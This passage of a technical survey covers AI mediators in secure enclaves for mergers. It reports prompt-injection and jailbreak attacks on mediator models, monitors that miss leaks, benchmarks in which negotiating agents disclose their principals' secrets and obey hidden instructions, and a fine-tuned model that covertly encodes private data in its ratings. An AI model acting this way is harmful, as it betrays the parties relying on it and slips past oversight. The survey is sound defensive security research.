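The buyer can also learn a secret from honest answers. Suppose the seller's lowest price is 42 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the program says only whether a proposed price is high enough. The buyer proposes the midpoint of the remaining range each time:

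| Proposed price | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | yes | 0 to 50 |
| 25 | no | 25 to 50 |
| 37.5 | no | 37.5 to 50 |
| 43.75 | yes | 37.5 to 43.75 |
| 40.63 | no | 40.63 to 43.75 |
| 42.19 | yes | 40.63 to 42.19 |
| 41.41 | no | 41.41 to 42.19 |

After *n* answers, the range of possible prices is 100/2ⁿ wide. After seven answers, it is 100/128, or about 0.78, wide, so the buyer knows the price to within one unit.

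Random refusals make a single "no deal" less revealing, but they only slow the extraction. If the program turns a quarter of all "yes" answers into "no", every "yes" is still true. The buyer can therefore ask each question up to three times, stopping at the first "yes". The chance that an acceptable price is refused all three times is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. The buyer then needs at most 21 sessions instead of the original seven, with a small risk of error.

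Binding offers help more. If a "yes" obliges the buyer to pay, the buyer can't safely start at 50 and has to start low and raise its offer gradually. In steps of one unit, it reaches the seller's lowest price of 42 only on the 42nd attempt. But it then buys the company at that price, so the seller still needs to limit the number of attempts.

Offers in a negotiation can be as revealing as answers. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of a buyer with a secret budget of $3,000 who offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking increases suggest where the budget lies. In an enclave with two negotiators, the other side's agent sees every offer and could use the pattern to set its price.

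Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. Three prediction programs estimated the budget to within about $300, or 5% of that range, in 82 to 83% of cases. This isn't very surprising, because the simulated buyer followed a fixed formula and offered its whole budget in the last round. Random changes to the offers reduced the programs' accuracy to between 33 and 40%. They also lowered the negotiations' success rate from 97.0% to 90.4% and made negotiations about 43% longer. The average agreed price rose from 89% to 91% of the budget, which Rani counts as a gain, although a buyer would presumably prefer to pay less.

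The method has a differential-privacy guarantee, but the privacy loss ε adds up over the rounds. With Rani's settings, the last round alone contributes 1/0.05 = 20. An offer could then be e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely under one budget as under a neighbouring one, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. The measured drop in accuracy is better evidence, but Rani's observers only watched, while a real opponent can choose its own offers to test the limit.

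### A mediator that checks its own answers

Duddu and He built a prototype that tries to stop leaks through the output. They call it a trusted model environment, and it puts into practice the similar idea of Shumailov and colleagues. It runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100. They tested it with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Ministral-8B, gemma-2-9b and OLMo-2-7B) on three tasks:

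- In the document task, one party submits a text and others ask questions about it. The data were 250 passages with five questions each.
- In the set task, each party submits a group of short Wikipedia abstracts, and everyone learns only which categories all the groups share.
- In the database task, parties ask questions whose answers are in a private collection of 1,000 passages.

A tool from Microsoft called Presidio marked the names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers that the answers must not reveal.

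The prototype has three defences. The first is adversarial training, which prepares the model for hostile questions. Instead of writing such questions by hand, the training program disturbs the numbers inside the model while it reads, looking for the disturbance most likely to cause a leak. It then adjusts the model to resist that disturbance. Slightly simplified, it minimises

E[ max −log(1 − P(leak | h + δ)) ] + β × KL(new model, original model)

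Here *h* is the model's internal state, δ is a disturbance of limited size over which the maximum is taken, and P(leak) is the probability that the answer contains a protected item. The KL term measures how far the model's answers drift from those of the original, and β sets the penalty for this drift. Training changes only an add-on with about 2% as many parameters as the model.

A second language model, Qwen3-8B, then monitors each answer before release to check whether it reveals anything protected, even indirectly. If an answer does, the same model paraphrases it to remove the secret.

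Duddu and He attacked the system with two published methods. One searches automatically for disguised requests that work, and the other fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. They gave both methods the list of protected items, which a real attacker would normally have to discover first. The table shows the share of answers that contained a protected item word for word.

| Task | Model | Model alone | After training | All defences |
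|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Ministral-8B | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Document | gemma-2-9b | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Document | OLMo-2-7B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Sets | Ministral-8B | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Sets | gemma-2-9b | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Sets | OLMo-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Database | Ministral-8B | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Database | gemma-2-9b | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Database | OLMo-2-7B | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

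If paraphrased leaks count too, the rates in the document task with all defences are still only 0.01 to 0.03.

Training alone does not reliably prevent leaks. Duddu and He also asked questions that invited the model to describe or spell out a secret. In the database task, training raised gemma's verbatim leakage on these questions from 0.61 to 0.89, and only the monitor and paraphraser brought it down to 0.05. In the document task, training made all three models leak more often in reply to ordinary questions.

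The monitor also makes mistakes. It missed one or two leaks per model among 200 test answers in the document task, but up to 13 in the set task. With OLMo, it caught only three quarters of the leaks in that task.

### Costs in time and accuracy

Without the defences, a model answers a question in about 2 to 3 seconds. The monitor adds 8.6 seconds, and the paraphraser adds another 29.4 if it has to rewrite the answer. An answer that passes the monitor therefore takes about 11 seconds, and a rewritten one takes about 40. Neither delay matters much in a merger negotiation. Processing four queries together cuts the time for checking and rewriting from about 60 to 16 seconds per query.

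The defended models scored lower on unrelated tests of general knowledge and common sense. In the document task, accuracy on these tests fell by 5.3 percentage points for Ministral, 4.4 for gemma and 0.6 for OLMo. In the other two tasks, it fell by 2.1 to 4.7 points. The models usually did the tasks themselves almost as well as before, but gemma's score in the set task fell from 0.78 to 0.64 out of 1.

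Response times can reveal secrets too. A longer list of shared categories takes longer to write, so Duddu and He make the model generate a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words) for every answer. But from the gap between 11 and 40 seconds, the buyer could infer that the monitor found something, and so that its question came close to a secret. The program could avoid this by returning every answer after 40 seconds.

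In the database task, the host might identify relevant records by observing which ones the program reads. The prototype therefore reads every record in a fixed order for each query, which reduced an observer's chance of identifying a relevant record from 0.63 to 0.05. The work grows in proportion to the size of the database, and with 80 records the extra work was about 26 times that of ordinary retrieval.

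### What the chain of attestations proves

As in property attestation, the program signs a record of each step. With *h* for a hash function, and leaving out the nonce that every record also contains, the main records are

σ_model = Sign(h(weights))

σ_input = Sign(h(input))

σ_answer = Sign(h(prompt, σ_input, σ_model, answer))

σ_monitor = Sign(h(monitor, σ_answer, verdict))

The model record identifies the weights, including the add-on from adversarial training, so the seller can check that the model has this defence. The input record commits the seller to a specific ledger without showing it to the buyer. The answer record proves that this model, with the agreed prompt and the committed inputs, produced this answer. Because it contains the first two records, nobody can replace the model or the ledger afterwards without invalidating the answer record. The monitor record proves that the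 agreed monitor examined this answer and produced the recorded verdict. Two more records cover rewritten answers and the scan of the database.

None of this proves that the verdict is correct. If the monitor overlooks a leak, the record is just as valid.

The records may also leak information, as a published hash of a price would. The record of a rewritten answer depends on σ_answer, which contains a hash of the original answer with the secret still in it. If that answer was short, the program would have to add a secret random value here too.

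The program hashes the weights once, at startup, which takes about a minute. After that, hardware attestation adds less than 0.2% to the running time. When there are several parties, the program combines the hashes of their results in a tree, and the hardware signs only the top hash. Each party receives only the other hashes it needs to check its own result.

### How far the prototype's results apply

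The low leakage rates cover only the items that Presidio marked. If the tool missed a secret, the training did not protect it, the monitor did not check for it, and the test did not count its disclosure. Duddu and He therefore call the measured leakage a lower bound. The problem is worse in a merger, because a company's most valuable secrets are often not names or dates. For example, no tool of this kind would mark the sentence "we lose money on every scanner".

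In the tests, the models also never had to choose between answering correctly and protecting a secret, because Duddu and He removed questions whose correct answer overlapped with a protected item. A mediator would face that choice constantly. In a merger, almost every useful answer depends on a secret, and the companies have to decide how much each answer may reveal.

For paraphrased leaks, the judge was another copy of Qwen3-8B, the model that also served as monitor and paraphraser. The judge may well miss the same disguised leaks as the monitor, so the true rate could be higher. The figures for verbatim leaks don't have this problem because they come from a simple text search.

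The mediating models were small, and the attacks belonged to only a few families. Duddu and He also tried questions optimised to get past both the model and the monitor, and report that these were ineffective after adversarial training. This is encouraging, but skilled human attackers with weeks to prepare might find attacks that an automated search misses.

Even a low leakage rate becomes a problem if the buyer can keep asking, because the test counts each answer separately. With all defences, gemma still leaked verbatim in 5% of its answers to indirect questions. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one leak in 14 attempts would be

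1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

Real attempts are probably not independent, since a question that fails once may always fail. But the buyer can also learn from each failure.

### How readily negotiating agents leak

When two negotiators share an enclave, the seller's agent talks directly to the buyer's agent and has to keep its secrets in conversation. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), which introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, measured how well 17 open-weight models do this. The models revealed their principal's limit in 2 to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. When the other side used a pretext to ask for a secret, the models gave it away in 2 to 56% of cases. They also followed 5 to 57% of the instructions hidden in the other side's messages, such as a fake compliance notice asking for a passport number.

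In this test, if an agent reveals its limit, the simulated opponent offers exactly that amount. A simple rule-based agent obtained 70% of the available gain on average when it kept its limit secret, and none when it added one sentence stating the limit. Liu notes that current language models often fail to exploit such a disclosure, so the real loss may be smaller. The models Liu ran had at most 120 billion parameters and used little or no step-by-step reasoning.

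More capable models can leak more. In *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025), a service provider's agent asked for private information over several turns, each time giving a reason that fitted the task. In travel planning, this worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash in 28% of attempts and against GPT-5 in 89%. GPT-5 also completed more of the required plan, 97% compared with Gemini's 83%. But usefulness and leakage don't always rise together, since Claude Sonnet 4 completed almost as much of the plan as GPT-5 (95%) and leaked in 56% of attempts.

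Agents also leak secrets when nobody is attacking them. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 200 group negotiations in which private information matters for the solution, such as a utility company's hidden deadline. When told exactly which facts to withhold, GPT-5 at least partly revealed 25% of them, and GPT-4 revealed 56%. Without that instruction, the figures were 35% and 61%.

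Newer models have the same problem. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), agents based on GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's software for building agents completed 97% of 936 tasks on the first run, but leaked protected information in 45% of them. Over repeated runs, the share of tasks with a leak rose to 54%. The same model leaked less with different agent software, so a principal would have to test the whole agent, not just the model.

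Each of these agents represented one side, so their leakage rates don't apply directly to a neutral mediator, which has a narrower job but holds both sides' secrets.

### Defences and what they cost in usefulness

A fixed output format limits leakage even if the buyer gains complete control of the model. Shumailov and colleagues suggest describing the permitted outputs in a formal regular language, which is a pattern that ordinary code can check, and running the check in a separate enclave. Compared with the single bit of a yes or no, an answer of 200 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could carry up to

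200 × log₂ 10,000 ≈ 2,660 bits

Even a one-bit answer can reveal confidential information. A buyer who controls the model could make it answer "yes" if the largest customer's name begins with a letter from A to M. Error messages must also be restricted to "yes" or "no", because a third possible output raises the limit on leakage from one bit to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

If the answer is "no", this protection also keeps the companies from learning whether the price, the debts or the overlap in products was the problem, so they can't fix it. An ordinary negotiator might have found a solution, such as selling one of the factories first.

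Limiting the number of queries works well with short outputs. After three yes-or-no answers, the seller's lowest price can still be anywhere in a range of 12.5 units instead of 0.78. But the limit also stops an honest buyer that has raised its budget from trying a fourth time. As with repeated sales of the recipe, the count has to be kept outside the enclave, so that the host can't reset it by restarting sessions. The seller also has to notice when a subsidiary or adviser asks on the buyer's behalf.

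Information flow control restricts where secrets may go within a system. In the strictest form, a program labels secret data and blocks every output that depends on it. This would block every answer from a mediator, because even "no deal" depends on the seller's price. The parties therefore have to exempt certain outputs, which means using a fixed format again. The prototype's monitor is a looser version that judges the text of each answer. It allows useful explanations, but it adds about 9 to 38 seconds and occasionally misses a leak.

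A program that checks only actions would not be enough to prevent disclosure. Liu tested one that stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but left disclosure unchanged, because it did not read the messages. Stricter instructions reduced violations in the same experiment, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. Liu tested only one model, Qwen3.5-9B. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which trains agents with a reward for progress and a penalty for leakage, likewise notes that an agent can leak less by saying less but may then get less done.

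The program can also use a separate copy of the model for each party. One copy reads the buyer's files and another reads the seller's, and each fills in a form with agreed fields, such as revenue, debts and price. Ordinary code then compares the forms. An instruction hidden in the buyer's merger plan reaches only the copy that hasn't read the seller's ledger, so it can't extract the ledger's contents. It can still make that copy enter false figures, but the buyer could have submitted false figures anyway.

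The copies must not exchange free text, because it could carry a hidden instruction from one to the other. *AgentLeak* (2026) therefore counts leaks in the internal messages between agents as well as in their final output.

Separate copies have almost no drawback for comparing prices except the extra computing time. They are much less useful for deciding whether two businesses fit together, because the companies would have to know in advance which facts matter. If they don't, one model has to read both companies' books.

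## Prototypes that check whether private inputs are true

In the merger, the mediator's signed records show which ledger the agreed model read, but not whether the seller invented half of the customers in it.

Suppose the seller submits a bank statement showing $12 million in cash. The seller could have forged it, the bank's record could be wrong, or the seller could owe another bank $9 million that the statement doesn't show. Researchers have built good tools for checking where a document came from, but it is much harder to check whether the document is accurate and complete.

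### Signed documents

The simplest solution is for the bank to sign the statement, as the auditor could sign the ledger, so that the program can confirm a single fact such as "cash above $10 million". The World Wide Web Consortium has a standard format for such signed claims, called verifiable credentials. The academic system zk-creds also lets an issuer revoke a credential, which matters because a true statement may later become false. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) points out that such systems handle only structured data, such as a date of birth or a balance.

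OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued*, part of a course on private AI, describes signing keys that belong to a group, such as all the doctors in a town. A patient could then prove that one of those doctors signed a report without revealing which one.

The signature shows where the data came from. The buyer relies on the signer for accuracy, and for completeness the signer must explicitly vouch that nothing is missing, as an auditor might for a full set of accounts. The bank also has to agree to sign. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019) object in *DECO* that this requirement lets websites decide which of a customer's own data the customer may pass on.

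### An enclave that logs in to the bank

Websites already authenticate what they send through TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, but this convinces only the person at the browser. A bank's server, for example, identifies itself with a public-key signature when the session starts, then protects the data with secret keys that it shares with the customer's browser. Since the customer holds the same keys, she could forge a statement that passes every check, so a saved copy of the session doesn't prove to anyone else what the bank sent.

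Town Crier, a system from 2016, solves this by running the browser's end of the session in an enclave. A seller could use it as follows:

1. The seller checks the enclave's attestation and sends it the bank's address and the login details over an encrypted channel.
2. The enclave opens a TLS session with the bank and checks the bank's certificate. The session keys never leave the enclave.
3. The enclave downloads the statement and extracts the fact that the buyer wants.
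4. It signs this fact together with the name of the source.

The host carries the traffic and can block it, but can't change it without being detected. If the same enclave also runs the mediator, the last step is unnecessary because the statement is already inside that enclave.

The drawback is that the seller's password is now in the enclave too. Zhang and colleagues note that using several enclaves would make a false answer less likely but wouldn't protect privacy, since breaking any one of them could expose the session and the login.

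### Proofs about an encrypted session

DECO avoids special hardware by splitting the customer's end of the session between two parties. The seller acts as the prover, and someone the buyer trusts acts as the verifier. Slightly simplified, the protocol works like this:

1. The seller and the verifier open the session together. The bank ends up with an authentication key *k*, the seller with a share k₁ and the verifier with a share k₂, where k = k₁ + k₂. The bank sees an ordinary TLS connection.
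2. The two parties compute the request jointly, so that neither learns the whole key.
3. The bank sends the statement in encrypted form, and the seller commits to exactly what arrived.
4. Only then does the verifier reveal k₂. The seller can now check the statement, but it is too late to forge another one.
5. The seller produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Here the claim is that the committed statement contains a balance above $10 million.

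Over a wide-area network, the joint opening took 2.85 seconds and the request 2.52 seconds. The proofs for the three applications that Zhang and colleagues built took another 3 to 13 seconds.

A seller can also reveal only selected parts of the page, which could let it cheat. For example, it could send itself one dollar with the payment reference "Balance: $12,000,000", then reveal only those words from the genuine bank page. Zhang and colleagues therefore require a proof that the text is in the right place in the page's structure.

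TLSNotary, an open-source project, offers a similar joint protocol and in 2026 added a faster alternative called proxy mode. As TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes, the verifier forwards and records the encrypted traffic between the seller and the bank. The seller then proves in zero knowledge that the recording belongs to a real session with that bank. For a short request and a two-kilobyte answer over a cable connection, TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) reports 14.5 seconds for the joint protocol and 1.6 seconds for proxy mode. On fibre, they took 3.6 and 1.0 seconds. Much of the difference on slow connections comes from about 30 megabytes of cryptographic material that the joint protocol has to upload first. The software is still unfinished. PSE's project roadmap, *TLSNotary*, lists support for TLS 1.3, the newer version of TLS, as paused.

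The choice of verifier matters more here than speed. In either mode, a verifier that colludes with the seller can vouch for a session that never took place. The mediator's own enclave could be the verifier, but proxy mode would then be a poor choice because it assumes that no attacker sits between the verifier and the bank, and all of the enclave's traffic passes through the host. The seller knows the session keys in proxy mode, so a seller and a host working together could insert a fake bank statement. For a merger, the joint protocol is worth the extra seconds it takes.

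*VET Your Agent* (2025) applies such web proofs to AI agents. A notary takes part in the agent's connection to a website or other online service and signs a commitment to the transcript. The agent can later disclose selected parts of that transcript. A buyer's agent could use this to prove that a competing offer came from another supplier's website, but the agent could still leave out any worse offers it received.

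### True records that mislead

All of these methods would confirm that the seller has $12 million in one account, but none would reveal that it owes $9 million elsewhere, leaving it with only $3 million after that debt.

The program can ask for records that make it harder for the seller to leave things out. One bank can list all the accounts the seller holds there, and a tax return or credit register may cover other banks. Comparing these records can also expose omissions. For example, a large interest payment in the tax return may indicate a loan that the seller hasn't mentioned. But no bank can certify that its customer has no accounts elsewhere.

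The seller can also change the facts for a day. At 5% interest a year, borrowing $10 million overnight costs about $1,370, and the next morning's bank statement will be genuine. If the program instead requests the average balance over the past year, the seller would have to hold the loan all year, at a cost of about $500,000. Checking the source therefore makes it cost money to mislead the buyer, and the amount depends on which figure the program uses.

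Sometimes the source itself holds a false record. If the seller keeps its books with an online accounting service, it can enter an invented sale and then prove that the website displays it. Zhang and colleagues assume an honest server, and Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the sources don't collude with the person seeking the credential. These assumptions are plausible for a large bank but not for a website that the seller controls. The two companies have to agree beforehand on which sources count, and prefer those that neither can edit.

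### A language model that reads the records

Extracting a balance from a bank statement is easy, but deciding whether a company's customers are loyal is harder because somebody has to read contracts, payments and complaints together. Cryptography is little help with such judgments. Duddu and He cite reports that running a language model under encryption takes hundreds of seconds for each word or part of a word.

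Breckenridge and colleagues run the model in an enclave and feed it documents that the enclave fetches itself. The user chooses from a list of approved sites and supplies the logins. The model reads the documents under a fixed, public prompt, and the enclave signs the resulting claim along with the prompt and the sources. In one example, the model combines 14 months of regular bank deposits with payroll emails and concludes that a person has stable employment. The prototype runs on Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud. Google signs the attestation there, so users have to trust Google for this instead of Intel.

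The signature shows that the agreed model derived the claim from genuine documents, but not that the claim is true. To measure how far such claims can be from the truth, Breckenridge and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, read real Amazon purchase histories and rate each customer's familiarity with electronics from 1 to 10. Nobody knows the correct ratings, so they compared each of Qwen's ratings with the nearest of three from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ratings differed from one another by one or two points. Qwen's rating differed from the nearest one by 0.45 points on average.

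They then simulated customers who buy extra items to mislead the model. A search program picked the purchases, such as cheap electronics or other goods with technical words in their names. It raised the average error to 1.24 points with $20 to spend and to 1.75 with $100. The original purchases cost about $550 on average.

These errors include ratings that are too high and ratings that are too low, so they don't measure how far customers could raise their own ratings. Breckenridge and colleagues call the figures a lower bound because a better search might produce larger errors. Cheating could also cost less than the budget if customers return the goods afterwards. One proposed defence is to ignore recent purchases, which forces a cheat to plan ahead. Another is to have several models rate the same purchase history.

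When the attacker could insert any text, it could move the rating as far as it liked at no cost. This is a concern for sources such as email, which the prototype also supports, because anyone can send any text to an inbox for free. A company up for sale could ask a friendly customer to email it the kind of praise that raises the model's rating.

The buyer might also want to fine-tune the model that judges the seller, but a fine-tuned model could be trained to leak private information through its output. Breckenridge and colleagues trained a model to secretly encode a customer's gender in the last digit of a rating from 0 to 100, while keeping the rating within five points of the original. An observer could guess the gender correctly only 55 to 65% of the time, compared with 97 to 100% when the model's output was unrestricted. A written explanation would give the model much more room to hide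 information than a rating does.

The same method can check software that its owner won't publish. An auditing enclave reads the code and signs its findings together with a hash of the code. A user later compares this hash with the attestation of the running service. In a demonstration, the audit found a password-like key and a database vulnerability that the researchers had planted in a toy web server. This kind of audit is a working version of the "soft guarantee" that Shumailov and colleagues proposed for agents with secret source code.

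### Testing the goods inside the enclave

If the seller offers a program or a dataset, the buyer can test it instead of relying on documents. Suppose a start-up claims that its program finds 95% of lung tumours in hospital scans. The buyer has 400 scans it has never shown anyone, 200 with confirmed tumours and 200 without.

The start-up loads its program into the enclave, and the buyer's agent loads the scans. The program examines every scan with the network switched off, and the enclave releases only two figures. The program found 188 of the 200 tumours, or 94%, and raised a false alarm on 20 of the 200 healthy scans. Given the sample size, the true detection rate is probably between 90 and 97%, so the result fits the claim. The start-up can't have trained its program on the answers, and the buyer hasn't seen the code. The enclave can also sign hashes of the program, the scans and the score,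 as in the property attestation of Chantasantitam and colleagues. The buyer can then check that the program it later receives is the one it tested.

This is much better evidence than a brochure, but it leaves several gaps:

- Half of the test scans showed a tumour, and 188 of the 208 alarms were correct. If only 5 in 1,000 people have one, the same program raises about 104 alarms per 1,000 people, of which fewer than 5 are correct.
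- The program may always miss a rare kind of tumour. If this kind makes up 1% of cases, there is a 13% chance that it doesn't occur among 200 tumours at all, and one or two misses would hardly stand out.
- The buyer's scans come from its own machines. The program may do worse on another manufacturer's images.
- A dishonest start-up could write a program that works well until a certain date.

The seller has reason to be suspicious too. If the buyer secretly labels 20 healthy scans as tumours, the program will appear to find only about 190 of 220 tumours, or 86%, and the buyer can demand a discount. The seller can't inspect the scans, so it would want a hospital's signature on each diagnosis.

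Buyers can also test data they can't see. OpenMined imagines 635 organisations that claim to have breast cancer data, only 40 of them well-known hospitals. A researcher could train a model on one of the unknown datasets, test it on a trusted one and publish a signed review if the model works. The more good reviews a dataset collects, the more its owner can charge. The first user takes a risk, so OpenMined suggests letting that person try the data for free. But the owner's friends could write the reviews, and OpenMined admits that such a system can only spread trust, not create it.

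Chantasantitam and colleagues can also prove statistics about a hidden dataset, such as the age distribution of its patients, and report less than 11% overhead for common operations. A buyer would learn whether the dataset has the right mix of patients, but the statistics would include any fabricated patient records.

An enclave can simulate a turbine blade or check the laboratory's calculations, but it cannot test the alloy itself. The engine maker will know whether the metal cracks only after thousands of hours in a real engine.

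### Deposits, warranties and payment by results

When the parties can't check a claim in time, they can make a false one expensive. Suppose a recipe is worth $50 million if the metal lasts and nothing if it doesn't. The laboratory knows that its recipe has an 80% chance of success, but the engine maker thinks the chance is equally likely to be 80% or 20%. The engine maker would therefore pay at most $25 million, the average value across those two possibilities. If the laboratory could earn $30 million elsewhere, it would refuse.

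The engine maker can avoid having to verify the recipe by offering $40 million, payable only if the metal lasts. A laboratory with the good recipe expects $32 million and accepts, while one with the weak recipe expects only $8 million. The engine maker keeps $10 million from every success and pays nothing for a failure.

But the laboratory has to wait years for its money, and it bears the risk that the engine maker installs the part badly. The engine maker also has a reason to report that the metal failed. The laboratory would want signed sensor data from the engines, and would have to ask whether the engine maker had shown it all the data.

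Under a warranty, the engine maker instead pays at once, and the laboratory refunds the money if the metal fails. This works only if the laboratory still has the money, so an enclave or a bank might hold part of the price as a deposit.

Deposits also work well against omissions, which the technical methods handle worst. In a merger contract, the seller can warrant that it has no undisclosed debts. If hiding a debt would raise the price by $9 million and a later audit would find it 75% of the time, a $12 million deposit removes the expected gain. But audits can be wrong. If an honest seller has a 2% chance of losing its deposit unfairly, it loses $240,000 on average and may ask for a higher price to make up for it.

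### Rules for partly reliable evidence

In practice, evidence usually rules out some lies but not others. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont modelled this in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986) by giving each type of player *t* a set M(t) of reports that it can make without being caught, whereas in the models of mediation described earlier, a player can report anything.

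For example, companies for sale have revenue of 80, 90 or 100 million dollars. The available records expose any exaggeration of more than 10 million, so

M(80) = {80, 90}, M(90) = {90, 100}, M(100) = {100}

leaving out understatements, which nobody has a reason to make here. The buyer wants only companies with revenue of at least 90 million. If the program accepts reports of 90, companies with 80 will exaggerate and get in. If it accepts only reports of 100, companies with 90 can exaggerate their way in, but companies with 80 can't. The second rule selects exactly the right companies, and it works only because some of them lie. No rule under which everyone reports honestly can do this, so the revelation principle fails. An AI agent that never exaggerates would report 90 and lose a deal that both sides wanted.

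Green and Laffont showed that honest reporting is enough if *t* can pass for *t″* whenever *t* can pass for *t′* and *t′* can pass for *t″*. The revenue example breaks this condition because 80 can pass for 90 and 90 for 100, but 80 can't pass for 100.

Hiding documents satisfies the condition because a company that can hide one account and then another can also hide both at once. The program therefore loses nothing by requesting every document, but companies will comply only if showing more never makes them worse off. This is no problem for a second account with money in it, but it means the price can't be lower for a company that reveals the $9 million debt than for one that hides it. The program can lower the price because of a debt only if companies without one can prove they have none, for example with an extract from a credit register that covers every lender.

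## Attacks by those who control the server's software

If the cloud company hosting the enclave can read its memory, wording the mediator's answers carefully won't protect the parties' secrets. Intel and AMD designed confidential virtual machines to resist attacks by the host. In the merger, the attacker could be an administrator whom the buyer has bribed or a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor.

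Even when the protection works, the host controls the disk and the network. It also decides when the virtual machine runs and which physical memory it gets, and can interrupt or pause it at any time, as Asad and colleagues describe. The attacks in this section use only such software powers, not probes or interposers attached to the machine.

Researchers have used these powers to attack enclaves in three ways. They have observed signals the protected program gives off, caused the program to malfunction, and stolen the key that signs attestations to pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave.

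### Observing the program

The enclave and the host share the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data. The host can time its own memory accesses to work out which addresses the enclave has just used, even though it can't read the enclave's data in the caches. If those addresses depend on a secret, the host can learn the secret from them.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) used such signals to recover what users typed to a language model inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. Before a model can process text, its tokenizer looks up each word or part of a word in a table. The table is public, so anyone who sees which entries the program visits can reconstruct the words. TDX lets the host temporarily block pages of the virtual machine's memory, which reveals when the program moves from one page to another.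 Cache signals then narrow the location of each access to 64 bytes.

Prompts recovered from a single run were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. Errors that small would do little to protect a secret such as a recipe. Using a graphics processor in confidential mode doesn't prevent the attack, because the tokenizer normally runs on the CPU. The attack worked on three generations of Xeon processors. The test machines ran at a fixed clock speed with one virtual processor per guest, so measurements on a busy cloud server would probably be noisier.

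Intel and AMD both exclude side channels of this kind from their guarantees. Intel replied in an announcement, *TDXRay* (2026), that software inside the enclave can prevent the leak if developers follow Intel's guidance. AMD replied in its own *TDXRay* (2026) that the techniques are known and outside the SEV-SNP threat model, and it recommended code whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets.

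Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer for Llama 3.2's full vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Its memory accesses look the same whatever the text, and the researchers found the slowdown acceptable because running the model takes much longer than tokenizing. Duddu and He's prototype follows the same principle by reading every database record in a fixed order. But the two companies would have to check every part of the mediator that handles a secret for memory accesses that depend on that secret.

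Cryptographic keys can leak in similar ways. SecurityWeek reported that researchers from the University of Lübeck had bypassed a TDX safeguard against running a virtual machine one instruction at a time. Their attack, *TDXdown*, recovered private signing keys.

On AMD chips, the encrypted memory itself leaked information. Wilke's dissertation explains that SGX and TDX stop the host's software from reading ciphertext, while AMD's SEV-SNP only stops it from writing. The same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so the host could tell when a variable returned to an earlier value. Newer AMD chips have a feature that hides the ciphertext, but it must be switched on.

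### Changing what the program does

A running program stores temporary data and the addresses it must return to in an area of memory called the stack. The processor tracks the current position in the stack with a pointer. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found in *StackWarp* that an undocumented switch in AMD processors lets the host move this pointer inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. The attack requires hyperthreading, which lets one core run two streams of instructions at once. If the virtual machine runs one stream and the host runs the other, the host can make the virtual machine read the wrong value or return to the wrong address.

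With this, the researchers logged in without the right password and gained full control of the virtual machine's operating system. They also calculated a 2,048-bit private key from one faulty signature. Anyone with full control of the mediator's operating system could read both companies' books, and the launch measurement would still be correct.

AMD released new microcode, the updatable low-level code inside the processor, to fix the problem. Switching off hyperthreading also stops the attack.

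*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, ETH Zurich) attacks the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. When the host turns on SEV-SNP, AMD's security processor writes the table's first entries. These writes travel through connections inside the chip that the untrusted boot firmware helps to configure. The attack changes the routing so that the writes never reach memory. The security processor still reports a successful start, but the host keeps control of the table.

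Once the victim had checked the attestation, the host could switch on a debugging mode and read or change all of the virtual machine's memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. In 1,006 experiments, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The victim couldn't detect it.

The host could also start its own program and replace that program's measurement with that of the agreed program. AMD's security processor then signed the false report with its real key. Schlüter and colleagues report that this forgery succeeded 100% of the time.

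The researchers tested the attack on a single server whose motherboard accepts modified firmware. They didn't try it in a cloud, because providers restrict firmware changes and a mistake could have ruined a rented machine. That restriction would stop an ordinary customer from carrying out the attack, but not the cloud provider.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) refers to "some Zen 5-based products" but lists firmware fixes for server chips going back to the EPYC 7003 series, two generations earlier. AMD rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10. It rates StackWarp 3.2 or 4.6, depending on the version of the scale, in *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*.

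These ratings are a poor guide for users of enclaves. The scale gives a lower score to attacks that require administrator rights, but an enclave is supposed to protect against the administrator. AMD also scored neither attack as a loss of confidentiality, although Fabricked can read all of the memory and StackWarp exposed a private key.

Researchers may well find more flaws of this sort. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde) describes a related attack that makes the same security processor write values the attacker chooses. Intel's design has had serious flaws too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes an examination of TDX that Google carried out with Intel in 2025. The trade magazine CRN reported that Google found five vulnerabilities, which Intel later fixed, and that the worst would have let an operator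 completely defeat TDX's protection.

### How SGX lost its attestation keys

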